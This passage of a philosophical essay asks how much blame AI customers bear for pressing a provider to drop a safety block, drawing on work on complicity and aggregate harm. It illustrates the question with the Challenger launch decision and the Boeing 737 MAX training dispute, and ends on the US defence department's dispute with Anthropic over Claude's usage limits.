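These are good reasons to distinguish accomplices from principals, but they don't help much in comparing A and E. Both contribute through the provider, so they fall on the same side of Gardner's distinction. They also have the same intention and foresight, so Duff's reply doesn't separate them either.

Other philosophers, several of whom Blomberg discusses, give more weight to the relationship between the two parties. David Atenasio thinks that one person is responsible for another's act only if she has authorised him to act on her behalf. Eric Wiland thinks she can be responsible if the two are acting together and he takes direction from her. On views like these, A might be responsible for the provider's decision in a way that E can't be, because E never authorised the provider to do anything and gave it no directions.

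It isn't clear, though, that a customer's request gives the customer this kind of responsibility. Suppose a crime boss orders one of his men to kill someone. Blomberg agrees that the boss is responsible, but he thinks this is because the boss's authority lets him foresee that the man will obey, not because of the agreement between them. A has no such authority over the provider, which will probably do what suits its own business. The provider most plausibly acts on A's behalf if it lifts the block for A alone, at A's request. If it drops the block for everyone because the block was costing it money, A is only one of the people who benefit.

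F's case also counts against the sceptical view that a request matters only as evidence of purpose. F's letter is misleading evidence, because F doesn't want the block dropped. On the sceptical view, we should have no complaint about F once we learn this, but we still would. F knew that a letter from a $6 million customer might persuade the provider, and sent it anyway to keep its clients happy. F may even be worse than B, which at least needed a different model. F could have told its clients the truth, that the block protects people and F didn't want it dropped.

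The sceptic can explain most of this. F took a needless risk with other people's safety, and we can blame it for that without treating requests as special. But F also told the provider that a major customer saw nothing wrong with dropping the block. That was false, and the provider's managers may have relied on it. In this case the request does some harm of its own, because F uses it to support something F thinks is wrong.

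An open request can also count in a buyer's favour, because it is honest about what the customer wants and gives the provider a chance to respond. If A writes, the provider can explain what the block is for or suggest another way to do the work. If E just closes its account, the provider is under pressure but has to guess what would bring the business back.

The sceptical view therefore seems mostly right. A is worse than B mainly because A was trying to get the provider to do wrong and could so easily have refrained. A's request adds a little to its blame by making the wrong look respectable, but not enough to make A clearly worse than E, which had the same aim and used money instead of words.

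### The $3,000 buyers

Comparing C with a single D firm is like comparing A with B, but with much less at stake. C asks the provider to drop the block, while the D firm silently leaves. Each spends $3,000 a year and has very little chance of changing the provider's mind.

This affects the D firm's blame more than C's. B knows that taking away $6 million puts real pressure on the provider, so it can't claim its decision was harmless. A D firm can reasonably think that nobody will change a safety policy over $3,000. If we blame silent buyers for the danger they knowingly add, then a D firm considered by itself deserves very little blame. The next section takes up the harder question of whether it can ignore the other 1,999 firms.

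C is also unlikely to succeed, but it is trying to. Its small account makes its request less dangerous than A's, though its aim is no better.

The difference in blame between C and a single D firm may therefore be easier to see than the difference between A and B, even though less blame is involved. C tried to get the provider to do wrong, while the D firm didn't try to and had little reason to think it would have that effect. B didn't try to either, but it knew it might well have that effect.

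C can point out that its letter changed nothing, but C is still responsible for writing it. If C says it asked only because it was sure nobody would listen, we might wonder why it asked.

A small buyer can also have E's purpose. A D firm might cancel its $3,000 account because it hopes to help force the provider to drop the block. Its owner wants the block gone as much as C does, and is about as unlikely to make any difference, so it would be strange to blame C much more just because C put its wish in a letter. In practice we would probably blame only C, because the provider has C's letter on file, while the other firm looks just like the D firms that left for convenience.

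## What does a buyer answer for when purchases only add up?

Each of the 2,000 D firms silently took $3,000 a year away from the provider. Together they took $6 million, as much as buyer B. Suppose the provider works out why they left and drops the block, and people get hurt. The owner of one D firm has a defence that B lacks. If she had stayed, the provider would still have lost $5,997,000 and would surely have made the same decision, so nobody got hurt because of her. The other 1,999 owners can say the same. If they are all correct, the firms together did a lot of harm, although no single firm did any.

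Philosophers usually discuss this problem with other examples, such as voting, pollution and meat. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a factory whose tall chimney spreads poison so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of it. One molecule does no harm, but thousands of other factories do the same, and people fall ill.

### Sharing out the harm

One way to answer the owner is to divide the harm equally, so that each D firm answers for one two-thousandth of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected this method in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, and Kagan gives a version of the reason. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough, and the fifth could instead have saved somebody whom no one else could reach. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth was right to stay with the group, even though her staying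 saved nobody and the other person died. Equal shares work no better for blame, because a person's blame doesn't shrink when more people do the same wrong.

People also ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Kagan sets this test aside because it means judging an act by results that the act itself doesn't have. The test would also put blame on too many acts. Nobody blames people for becoming dentists, even though we would starve if everybody became one.

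Parfit's own answer in 1984 looked at what people do together. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, but it would be absurd to say neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

That seems right about the gunmen, but both of them were trying to kill the man, whereas the D firms weren't trying to affect the block. It is also harder to say which firms belong to the set. If the provider would have dropped the block after losing 1,500 accounts, any 501 of the D firms could have saved the block by staying, and there is no reason to single out one group of 501 over another.

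Parfit made a similar claim about effects too small for anyone to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with him that we shouldn't ignore acts that do slight, painless harm to large numbers of people, such as those who allegedly suffered it after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. But she called his three main arguments "highly questionable".

In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft written four years after his chapter appeared, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to joint effects. He wrote that the mistake had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". A defender of his original conclusion can then appeal only to what each person does, or might do, alone.

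### One chance in a hundred

Parfit (1981) had already argued that a very small chance can matter if enough depends on it. He considered an American whose vote has one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. The expected benefit of her vote is the average American's gain from the better candidate winning, multiplied by the number of Americans and divided by 100 million. With 200 million Americans, that is twice the average American's gain, which may well justify going to vote.

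Kagan applies the same reasoning to shopping. In his example, a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 sets off an order for a whole crate. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens, which comes to one chicken on average.

We can do the same sum for the D firms with invented figures. Say the provider reviews its block each time 100 firms leave because of it, and each review loosens the block slightly, leading to five more injuries. If 2,000 firms leave, there are 20 reviews and 100 more injuries. A firm that doesn't know how many others are leaving has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a review, so on average it causes 0.05 injuries.

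Dividing 100 injuries among 2,000 firms gives the same figure, 0.05, but it now measures the risk that one owner took, given what she knew. That risk isn't trivial, since we would call a lorry driver reckless for taking a 1 in 100 chance of injuring five people to save himself some paperwork. The owner, like B, can at least say that the provider could have kept the block.

Kagan then corrects his own calculation. Whether a firm's departure is pivotal depends on how many firms leave in total, not on whether it is the hundredth to go. If exactly 100 firms leave, all 100 are pivotal, because there would have been no review if any one of them had stayed. In our example exactly 2,000 firms left, a multiple of 100, so every one of them was pivotal to the twentieth review. If one more firm had left, none of them would have been.

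It would be very odd if one latecomer could clear 2,000 owners of blame, so it seems more sensible to judge each owner by the chance she took. The table shows how that chance depends on what she knows, if all the totals she can't rule out, including her own firm, are equally likely.

| What the owner knows when she leaves | Chance that her firm adds a review | Injuries on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how many firms are leaving | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
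| The total will be from 2,401 to 2,500 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
| The total will be exactly 2,000 | Certain | 5 |
| The total will be exactly 2,067 | None | 0 |
| The total will be from 2,401 to 2,500, and the provider holds a review only after every 1,000 losses | None | 0 |

An owner might object that providers, unlike butchers, may have no set number of lost accounts that triggers a review, and that the managers just grow a little more worried with each loss. Kagan's reply to a similar objection, about a victim whose pain increases by tiny steps, also applies here. If someone asked the managers before the first loss, and again after each one, whether they would now drop the block, they would say no at the start and yes after the two-thousandth loss. One of those losses must therefore have changed their answer.

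### When the count is known

Kagan accepts the zeros in the table. If he had proof that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, he would know that his own purchase couldn't trigger an order, and he wouldn't object to it because of its effect on the order. He thinks this hardly matters in practice, because shoppers don't get such information.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks buyers often know enough about a seller to predict the effect of one purchase. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. A customer who knows these figures can see that Richard almost certainly won't sell exactly 18,001, so buying one T-shirt will almost certainly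 not change how many he prints. Kagan's method might instead lead a customer to conclude that the purchase adds about one T-shirt to Richard's output on average.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar slack. Shops sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, so they can sell a little more or less without changing their orders. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and a price change of one cent hardly affects the size of the herd. So we can't assume that a customer's chance of setting off a trigger is one divided by the number of purchases between triggers. That chance depends mostly on how far the market is from the next trigger, which people often know roughly.

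The D firms' 0.05 injuries can fall to zero in the same way, but rough knowledge of the total excuses an owner only if the reviews are far apart. Suppose the trade press reports that 2,401 to 2,500 firms will leave this year, and everyone knows that the provider reviews the block only after every 1,000 losses. The third review is at least 500 departures away, so no owner could trigger it. If the provider instead reviews the block after every 100 losses, the same report excuses no owner, because the total could still reach 2,500, which would trigger a review.

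An AI customer will rarely know even that much. Providers don't usually publish how many accounts they lose over a particular block, let alone how many it would take to change their minds. In this respect a D firm is more like Kagan's shopper than Richard's customer.

It also matters whether the provider keeps a running total of its losses. Richard burns his surplus every month, so an extra sale in May has no effect on what he prints in July. Similarly, if a provider looks only at the current quarter's losses, a departure that doesn't trigger a review that quarter has no effect on later ones. But if the provider adds up its losses from year to year, the same departure brings the next review closer.

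Budolfson also answers the common charge of complicity, that customers who buy from a wrongdoer support the wrong with their money. He argues that if one purchase can't be expected to change what a factory farm earns, it doesn't support the farm. The D firms can't use this argument, because they deal with the provider directly. The provider loses each firm's $3,000, and the only doubt is whether anyone acts on the loss.

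### Do the D firms take part in anything together?

Some philosophers think that people can contribute to an outcome without affecting whether it happens. In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky discusses a case of Parfit's in which many people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which is taken to a crowd of thirsty men in the desert who share the water equally. One pint more or less makes no noticeable difference to any of the men, but it seems natural to say that everyone who added a pint helped. Nefsky's test for whether an act helps is roughly whether, at the time of the act, the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people contribute. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky also argues that calculations of expected benefit like Kagan's face a dilemma when applied to one person's emissions.

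Her test for helping also applies to harm. A D firm doesn't have to be pivotal to help get the block dropped. It helps if it leaves in March, while the provider is still deciding, but not if it leaves in May, after the provider has announced its decision.

But helping in this sense can't be enough for blame. A firm that closes in March also costs the provider $3,000, and the provider may count its departure along with the others. Its owner has done nothing wrong. The other owners have a weaker excuse, since they left for a more convenient model, but they were only choosing a supplier.

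Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases shared blame on the intention to take part. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved so many aircraft that hardly any single crew affected the result. Some crews arrived when the city was already burning. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the destruction, because each deliberately took part in a raid he knew the others were carrying out with him.

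The D firms had no common plan, and each would have left even if all the others had stayed. They are like forty households that water their gardens on the hottest evening of the year and empty the village reservoir. Each household was careless at most. If the forty had instead agreed to open every tap at eight o'clock in order to empty the reservoir, any household that kept to the agreement would have taken part in draining it, even if it had only one slow tap.

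Kutz recognises that harms like pollution, which come from many people acting separately, are difficult for his theory. He suggests that people who share a way of life may come close to taking part in something together. That might be true of drivers in a city built around the car, but people who once used the same AI provider hardly share a way of life.

We might say instead that the 2,000 firms had a duty as a group not to press the provider. Kagan points out that it isn't clear how such a duty would apply to one member, who can't decide for the group. The problem is worse for firms that have never met and may not know who the others are.

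It seems that unconnected buyers don't act together in a way that makes each answer for the whole result. An owner answers for the risk she knowingly added. She still can't ignore the other 1,999 owners, because their purchases affect how large that risk is. Similarly, someone who puts one box on an empty lorry needn't think about the axles, but she should if she can see that the lorry is already sagging.

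### When customers organise

A campaign can give separate customers a common plan. The farm-supply wholesaler described earlier sells its strong weedkiller only to farms whose staff have taken a spraying course. Suppose sixty farms sign a letter saying they will all cancel their orders on 1 March unless the wholesaler drops the course requirement. The wholesaler would have given in if only forty had signed.

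A farmer who knows these numbers can tell that the wholesaler would have dropped the course even without her signature, so her expected effect is zero by Kagan's calculation. But she has joined a plan to get rid of the course, so on Kutz's view she shares responsibility for what the sixty farms do. She has also made a request backed by a threat. Most of us would blame her more than a farmer who changed wholesalers for convenience and had a real chance of being pivotal.

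The campaigners fall between buyer A and the D firms. Like A, they ask for the safeguard to be dropped, but like a D firm, each has only a little money at stake. They aren't all equally to blame. The farmer who wrote the letter and spent a week ringing her neighbours did more than the one who signed because his brother-in-law pressed him to. A farmer who happened to switch wholesalers on 1 March and had never heard of the letter isn't a campaigner, though the wholesaler will probably count her as one.

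### The big silent buyer and the small one who asks

A buyer who asks for a change can have far less influence than one who doesn't. C asked the provider to drop the block but has only $3,000 to spend, while B took away $6 million without saying anything.

Suppose the provider counts dollars instead of accounts, and reviews the block whenever it loses another $300,000, the value of 100 small accounts. B's departure then triggers all 20 reviews. On the earlier figures, 100 people get hurt, which is 2,000 times the average for one D firm. B can foresee this without knowing anyone else's plans, because its account is large enough to trigger the reviews alone.

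C's letter may count for more than $3,000, because a sensible company will assume that for every customer who writes, several others have the same complaint and don't write. But the letter would have to represent an enormous number of silent customers to have as much influence as B.

C has the worse aim, but B may still be more to blame. If B could easily have put up with the block and knew that leaving would probably get a hundred people hurt, B seems worse than C, whose letter was unlikely to hurt anybody. But if B couldn't do its work with the block in place, C may be worse, because it could easily have chosen not to write.

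B is also more to blame than any of the D firms, although together they took away the same amount. B's managers could see the whole $6 million when they decided. None of the 2,000 owners could, so the same pressure on the provider can come from one seriously blameworthy decision or from 2,000 that are each only slightly careless.

### Do people feel less responsible in a market?

The owners of the D firms may not feel that they did anything wrong. Economists have tested whether markets have this effect. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 if they would let the researchers kill a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers paid to keep alive the ones that participants spared.

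Of the 124 people who decided alone, about 46 per cent chose the money. Others had to trade for it. In one version, a seller who had charge of a mouse bargained with a single buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed, they got the money and the mouse died. Thirteen of the 18 sellers (72 per cent) were willing to trade for €10 or less. In larger markets, each with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 per cent of the 54 sellers were willing to do so.

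Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken moral values, possibly because the two people in a trade share the guilt and each can see that others are trading too. In the larger market, a seller who refused could also expect the buyer to find another seller's mouse. A D firm's owner makes a similar argument about the other 1,999.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir challenged this conclusion in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). They reran the main comparison and found the same kind of difference, but the traders had faced the choice repeatedly, while the people who decided alone had faced it once. Using extra treatments that separated trading from repetition, they found that repetition explained the decline in moral behaviour, and they found no support for the claim that trading itself caused it. A customer who decides every month whether to renew may become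 less scrupulous simply because the decision is repeated.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir tested whether people act more selfishly when they can say that somebody else would have done it anyway. Some participants knew that if they didn't act selfishly, another participant would get the chance to, while others had no such replacement. Having a replacement made people act selfishly more often, but only where no social norm condemned the act.

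There is hardly a settled norm about leaving an AI provider over a safeguard, so the D firms may find the excuse easy to make. If customers generally thought it shabby to leave over a block that protects other people, fewer might use the excuse. But these experiments measure what people do, and people can behave badly because they wrongly think their part doesn't matter. The results help explain why an owner might feel innocent, but we can't tell from them whether she is.

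### How experts rate developers and users

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is responsible for dealing with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered the same questions in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The experts rated seven roles from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for each of the 24 risks on which they had relevant knowledge.

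Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Most AI customers are either deployers, who put AI systems into their own products or operations, or users, who rely on the systems without changing them much. Saeri and colleagues say in one passage that users have at most moderate responsibility, but in another that deployers and users have moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Either way, the experts expected the most from developers and governments.

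One expert compared AI to social media, where people are responsible for the false stories they share but the platforms should "bear the brunt". Another thought users should sometimes be more responsible than developers. This expert argued that if we blamed knife-makers more than the people who use knives in crimes, the makers would end up producing blunt knives.

We can't tell from these ratings how much to blame a D firm. The experts rated roles, not purchases, and a firm can use an AI model for years without pressing anyone to change it. The survey's definition of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal part in the harm, and the survey had no separate question about who would be pivotal.

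One of the 24 risks, that developers racing for an advantage will release unsafe systems, is closer to the D firms' case. The experts put it among the five most severe. Customers who leave over safeguards add to that race. A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged this risk. Many companies of that size could be in B's position. Their managers may have thought about the risk without mentioning it in an annual report, but real buyers may well be less aware than B of the pressure they put on a provider when they leave.

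## What happened when customers pressed for a safety step to be dropped?

Investigators have documented two cases in which a supplier dropped or resisted a safety step that would have delayed a major customer or cost it money. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rocket motors, withdrew its advice to wait for warmer weather. In the 2010s, Boeing fought against requiring simulator training for pilots moving to its new airliner, the 737 MAX. Boeing had promised to pay Southwest Airlines if pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the older model. Seven people died on Challenger, and 346 died in two MAX crashes.

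NASA's managers argued with their supplier directly, while Southwest may only have signed a contract. To compare them, we need to know who raised the matter, what the customer knew, what it asked for and what pressure it applied. We also need to know whether the supplier would have done the same anyway, and whom the investigators blamed.

### The night before the launch

Each shuttle booster was built in segments, and rubber O-rings in the joints kept the hot gas in. Each joint had a primary O-ring and a second one behind it. The engineers worried that cold would make the rubber stiff and slow to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

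His testimony appears in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). NASA raised the subject of the cold first. On 27 January, the day before the launch, a manager at its Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about it. Thiokol's engineers were very concerned. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight more soot had got past the primary seal than on any other.

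At about 8.45 that evening, Thiokol's staff in Utah held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings reached 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, the head of Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said that he couldn't recommend launching either.

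Mulloy replied that the data didn't justify the advice, and that if the first seal was slow, the second would hold. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy may also have complained that NASA might now have to wait until April, though he doubted anyone in Utah had heard him.

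Kilminster then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 o'clock Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. Hardy asked him to put the recommendation in writing.

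The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "at the urging of Marshall" and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

### What did NASA actually ask for?

None of the witnesses the Commission quoted about the call remembered anyone from NASA telling Thiokol to change its advice or mentioning its contract. Mulloy denied directing the company to reconsider and pointed out that Thiokol had asked for the break. Hardy's remark was a complaint, which is only the third step on the five-step scale from buying to threatening.

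But a complaint from a customer that large can have the same effect as a request. Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, and that this time he felt he had to prove it wasn't. The engineers couldn't prove that because they had very little data about seals in such cold, so a lack of data that should have been a reason to wait became a reason to launch.

Thiokol would almost certainly not have changed its advice if Marshall had simply accepted it, since Lund and Kilminster had both already said no to the launch. Thiokol could probably also have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Hardy had said he wouldn't overrule the company, and another Marshall manager had earlier told the head of the shuttle office that they shouldn't launch if Thiokol persisted. Still, some of the pressure may have come from inside Thiokol. Mason said NASA's remarks had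 made little difference to his thinking, and the Online Ethics Center notes that Boisjoly described Mason himself as pressing for the launch.

It is harder to say what NASA knew, because different people there knew different things. Mulloy and Hardy had heard the engineers' evidence, but not the argument during the break, when everyone had muted their lines. When a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed with the new advice, nobody spoke up. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept urging Mulloy to delay. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Four officials elsewhere in NASA, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, hadn't heard of Thiokol's objection.

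NASA also differs from the AI customers discussed so far because it made the final decision. It helped bring about Thiokol's bad advice and then launched the shuttle itself, so it was both an accessory and a principal.

### Had everyone got used to the risk?

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, draws on a different explanation of that night by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal. Each time a shuttle returned safely with a scorched seal, the people responsible had more reason to think the problem was acceptable. On her account, nobody at Marshall knowingly risked the astronauts' lives, because they were applying a standard that had slipped a little at a time.

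Much of the Commission's evidence fits this account. NASA had listed the O-rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a 1985 flight returned with a badly worn seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row. His project didn't record the erosion as an anomaly, so it never triggered the reports that anomalies required. Thiokol had got used to the problem too. The certificate Kilminster signed on 9 January, stating that the boosters were ready to fly, didn't mention the O-rings.

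The simpler reading, that NASA pressured a reluctant supplier into agreeing, depends largely on the accounts of Lund and Boisjoly. They thought the call was unusual, but Hardy thought it was much like other discussions before a launch, with hard questions on both sides. His account would mean that Marshall tested Thiokol's reasoning as it always did and Thiokol's managers lost their nerve. Lund said he had never heard such things from Marshall before, which would mean that Marshall reversed the usual standard of proof for this launch.

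Both readings can be partly true. Vaughan's account explains well why the warning surprised Marshall so much, and customer pressure better explains why Thiokol's managers gave up advice they had given that same evening. Vaughan's account also makes Mulloy and Hardy less blameworthy, because they seem to have believed that the seals would hold. But it doesn't clear them, because the engineers had just explained why this launch was different from the earlier ones, and someone who has got used to a risk ought to listen to that.

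### Boeing's promise to Southwest

The second case concerns the 737 MAX, which Boeing announced in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient successor to the 737 NG. Southwest, which flies only 737s, was its first American customer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes the contract the two companies signed that December. Boeing would pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the two models interchangeably "due to any reason". If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also refund the cost of training beyond ten hours.

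People often describe this as a payment of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, as does a committee passage quoted by AirInsight, an aviation news site. In the fuller description, the $1 million depended on whether pilots could switch between the models, and the refund depended on the training. The committee evidently assumed that a simulator requirement would also trigger the $1 million, because it calculated that Boeing would then have owed Southwest nearly $400 million. That total seems to include 115 planes that Southwest had only an option to buy.

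The committee described the contract's terms but not who proposed them, so it isn't clear whether Southwest asked for this one or Boeing offered it. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran Boeing's MAX programme, and Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, told the committee that they had taken no part in the negotiations and knew little about the contract. An airline with thousands of 737 pilots might well insist on such a promise, and a manufacturer that wanted the order might well volunteer it.

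### How the promise could affect the training

The promise made extra training expensive for Boeing, so every new feature that pilots might need to practise with was a financial risk. Boeing also had a great deal of influence over whether the FAA would require the training, because the FAA would decide by judging how different the two models were to fly, and it got much of its information about that from Boeing.

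One such feature was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The following year, Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS, and one of them noted that calling it a new function might lead to more training. Boeing described it to the FAA as an addition to an older system. In 2015, officials in the FAA group that assessed training thought several other systems on the MAX might require simulator training, but they didn't list MCAS. They also didn't know that Boeing made it much more powerful in March 2016. That August, they provisionally approved training on a computer, which the FAA later estimated would take about two hours.

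MCAS activated when it shouldn't have on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots couldn't regain control, and both planes crashed. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots after all.

Probably not much of this was due to Southwest, and Boeing would very likely have resisted simulator training without that contract. Boeing had told all its customers that the MAX would need no such training, and it said the same in a press release two years before the FAA decided. Simulators were also scarce, so requiring them would have kept many airlines from flying their new planes. Even in January 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots. However, Leverkuhn said that compensating airlines would have been a larger problem for Boeing than the shortage, so promises like the one to Southwest may have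 strengthened Boeing's resolve.

Leverkuhn and Teal also gave the committee a reason based on safety rather than money. A pilot might fly one model in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and would be safer if they handled alike. That is a good reason to make the two planes similar, but it doesn't justify playing down their remaining differences.

At least one customer considered adding a safety step rather than dropping one. In 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked an airline out of giving its MAX pilots simulator training. He later boasted that his efforts with airlines had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

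### Why the passengers' suit failed

In 2019, a group of passengers sued Boeing and Southwest under a federal racketeering law. They alleged that Southwest had aggressively pressed Boeing to get the MAX approved without simulator training, and that the two companies had then hidden the danger. None of them had been in a crash, but they argued that they had paid too much for their Southwest or American Airlines tickets. If people had known about MCAS, they said, fewer would have wanted to fly on the MAX, and fares would have fallen.

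A trial judge allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of people who had bought about 200 million tickets, but the appeal court ordered him to dismiss it. Judge Oldham (2022), in *Earl v. Boeing Co*, reasoned that if the danger had become known, the airlines would have stopped flying the MAX, by choice or on the FAA's orders, rather than sell seats on it at a discount. With fewer planes in service, fares would probably have gone up. The passengers had therefore lost no money, and a federal court can't hear a claim from somebody who hasn't suffered an injury.

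In *Monahan v. Southwest Airlines Co* (2026), the Fifth Circuit also rejected a later suit against Southwest alone. Those passengers said Southwest had broken its promises about safe planes and trained pilots, but they too claimed only that they had overpaid for their tickets.

Neither court decided whether Southwest had pressured Boeing. The claim remains an allegation, and the rulings don't clear Southwest of it.

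### Arguing, paying and wanting a bargain

| | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the matter? | NASA asked about the cold, and Thiokol's engineers advised waiting | Unclear |
| What did the customer ask for? | No explicit request, but strong objections to the advice | A contract gave it compensation if pilots couldn't switch between models, but who proposed this is unclear |
| What pressure was there? | The disapproval of a major customer | $1 million per plane, plus some training costs |
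| What did the customer know? | Its booster managers had heard the engineers' reasons | In 2011 it couldn't have known how MCAS would perform in tests |
| Would the supplier have done it anyway? | Almost certainly not | Very likely |
| Whom did the investigators blame? | Managers at both NASA and Thiokol | Mainly Boeing and the FAA |

Marshall's managers were entitled to challenge Thiokol's judgement. Engineers can be overcautious, and a customer that never questions its supplier won't find out when its engineers are being overcautious. But a challenge does less harm if "we don't know" counts as a reason to keep the safeguard. Mulloy could have asked how confident Thiokol was that the seals would work at 26°F. Its engineers had no good answer, so he would have had to postpone the launch.

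The call also weakens a common excuse for buyers, that the supplier can always refuse. A customer that pressures its supplier to agree can't trust that agreement as much. Hardy relied on Thiokol to stop the launch if it was unsafe, but he had just shown Thiokol how much he disliked its advice. When Thiokol's managers gave way, NASA treated their new recommendation as independent evidence that it was safe to fly. Lucas wasn't worried when he heard about the engineers' concern the next morning, partly because he had seen Kilminster's signature.

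Paying for a result is different because the customer needn't discuss the safeguard. Southwest's contract worked like a guarantee and didn't ask Boeing to mislead the FAA. A buyer who has been told that two models are interchangeable can reasonably want compensation if they aren't. The contract also gave Southwest less reason to oppose the training, since Boeing would bear much of the cost. But Boeing also knew the most about MCAS and was the one explaining it to the FAA, and the words "due to any reason" made no exception for training that turned out to be necessary for safety. A customer that insists on such a term should be able to foresee this problem. If Boeing offered the term, Southwest is less at fault, though it could still have asked for the exception.

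The other airlines mostly wanted a plane that was cheaper to run. They are the closest thing here to aggregate demand, and Boeing built its marketing around what they wanted. It's hard to blame them much for that. Short training is safe if two planes really do fly alike, and Boeing had told the airlines that these did. For more than a year, Boeing also didn't tell some of them that a warning light for disagreeing sensors didn't work on most MAX planes.

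### What two disasters can't show

Both cases are famous because people died, so we can't use them to estimate how often pressure from customers leads to harm. Commissions don't investigate suppliers that withdrew a warning and turned out to be right. Customers may routinely challenge their suppliers and mostly improve the product, and many contracts may contain terms like Southwest's without anyone being harmed. To estimate the risk, we would also need to count those cases and the disasters in which no customer had pressed for anything.

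Knowing how things ended also affects how we judge the people involved. If the O-rings had held, few would remember that Hardy was appalled, though he would have said the same thing and known the same facts. Blomberg, who thinks luck can affect blame, could accept that Hardy is more to blame because the shuttle was lost. Even so, the loss doesn't show that he was more careless than a manager who said the same thing before a safe flight.

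The cases are also a poor test of whether asking is worse than buying. NASA and Southwest were both huge customers, and NASA spoke up while Southwest had a special contract. A fair test would compare them with a customer of similar size and knowledge that silently took its business elsewhere. But NASA had no other shuttle to buy, and Southwest, which flew only 737s, couldn't easily leave Boeing.

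## What have buyers asked of AI providers?

In late 2025, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, and the department threatened the company and then barred it from defence contracts. Because Anthropic sued, the two sides' negotiating emails are now public. Other buyers have wanted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws. Anthropic released it in April 2026 only for defensive work.

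### What the department asked for

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had used Claude since 2024. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They didn't allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

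These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model or technically block a forbidden use, so it relied on the department to keep its word. In July 2025, with both limits in place, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

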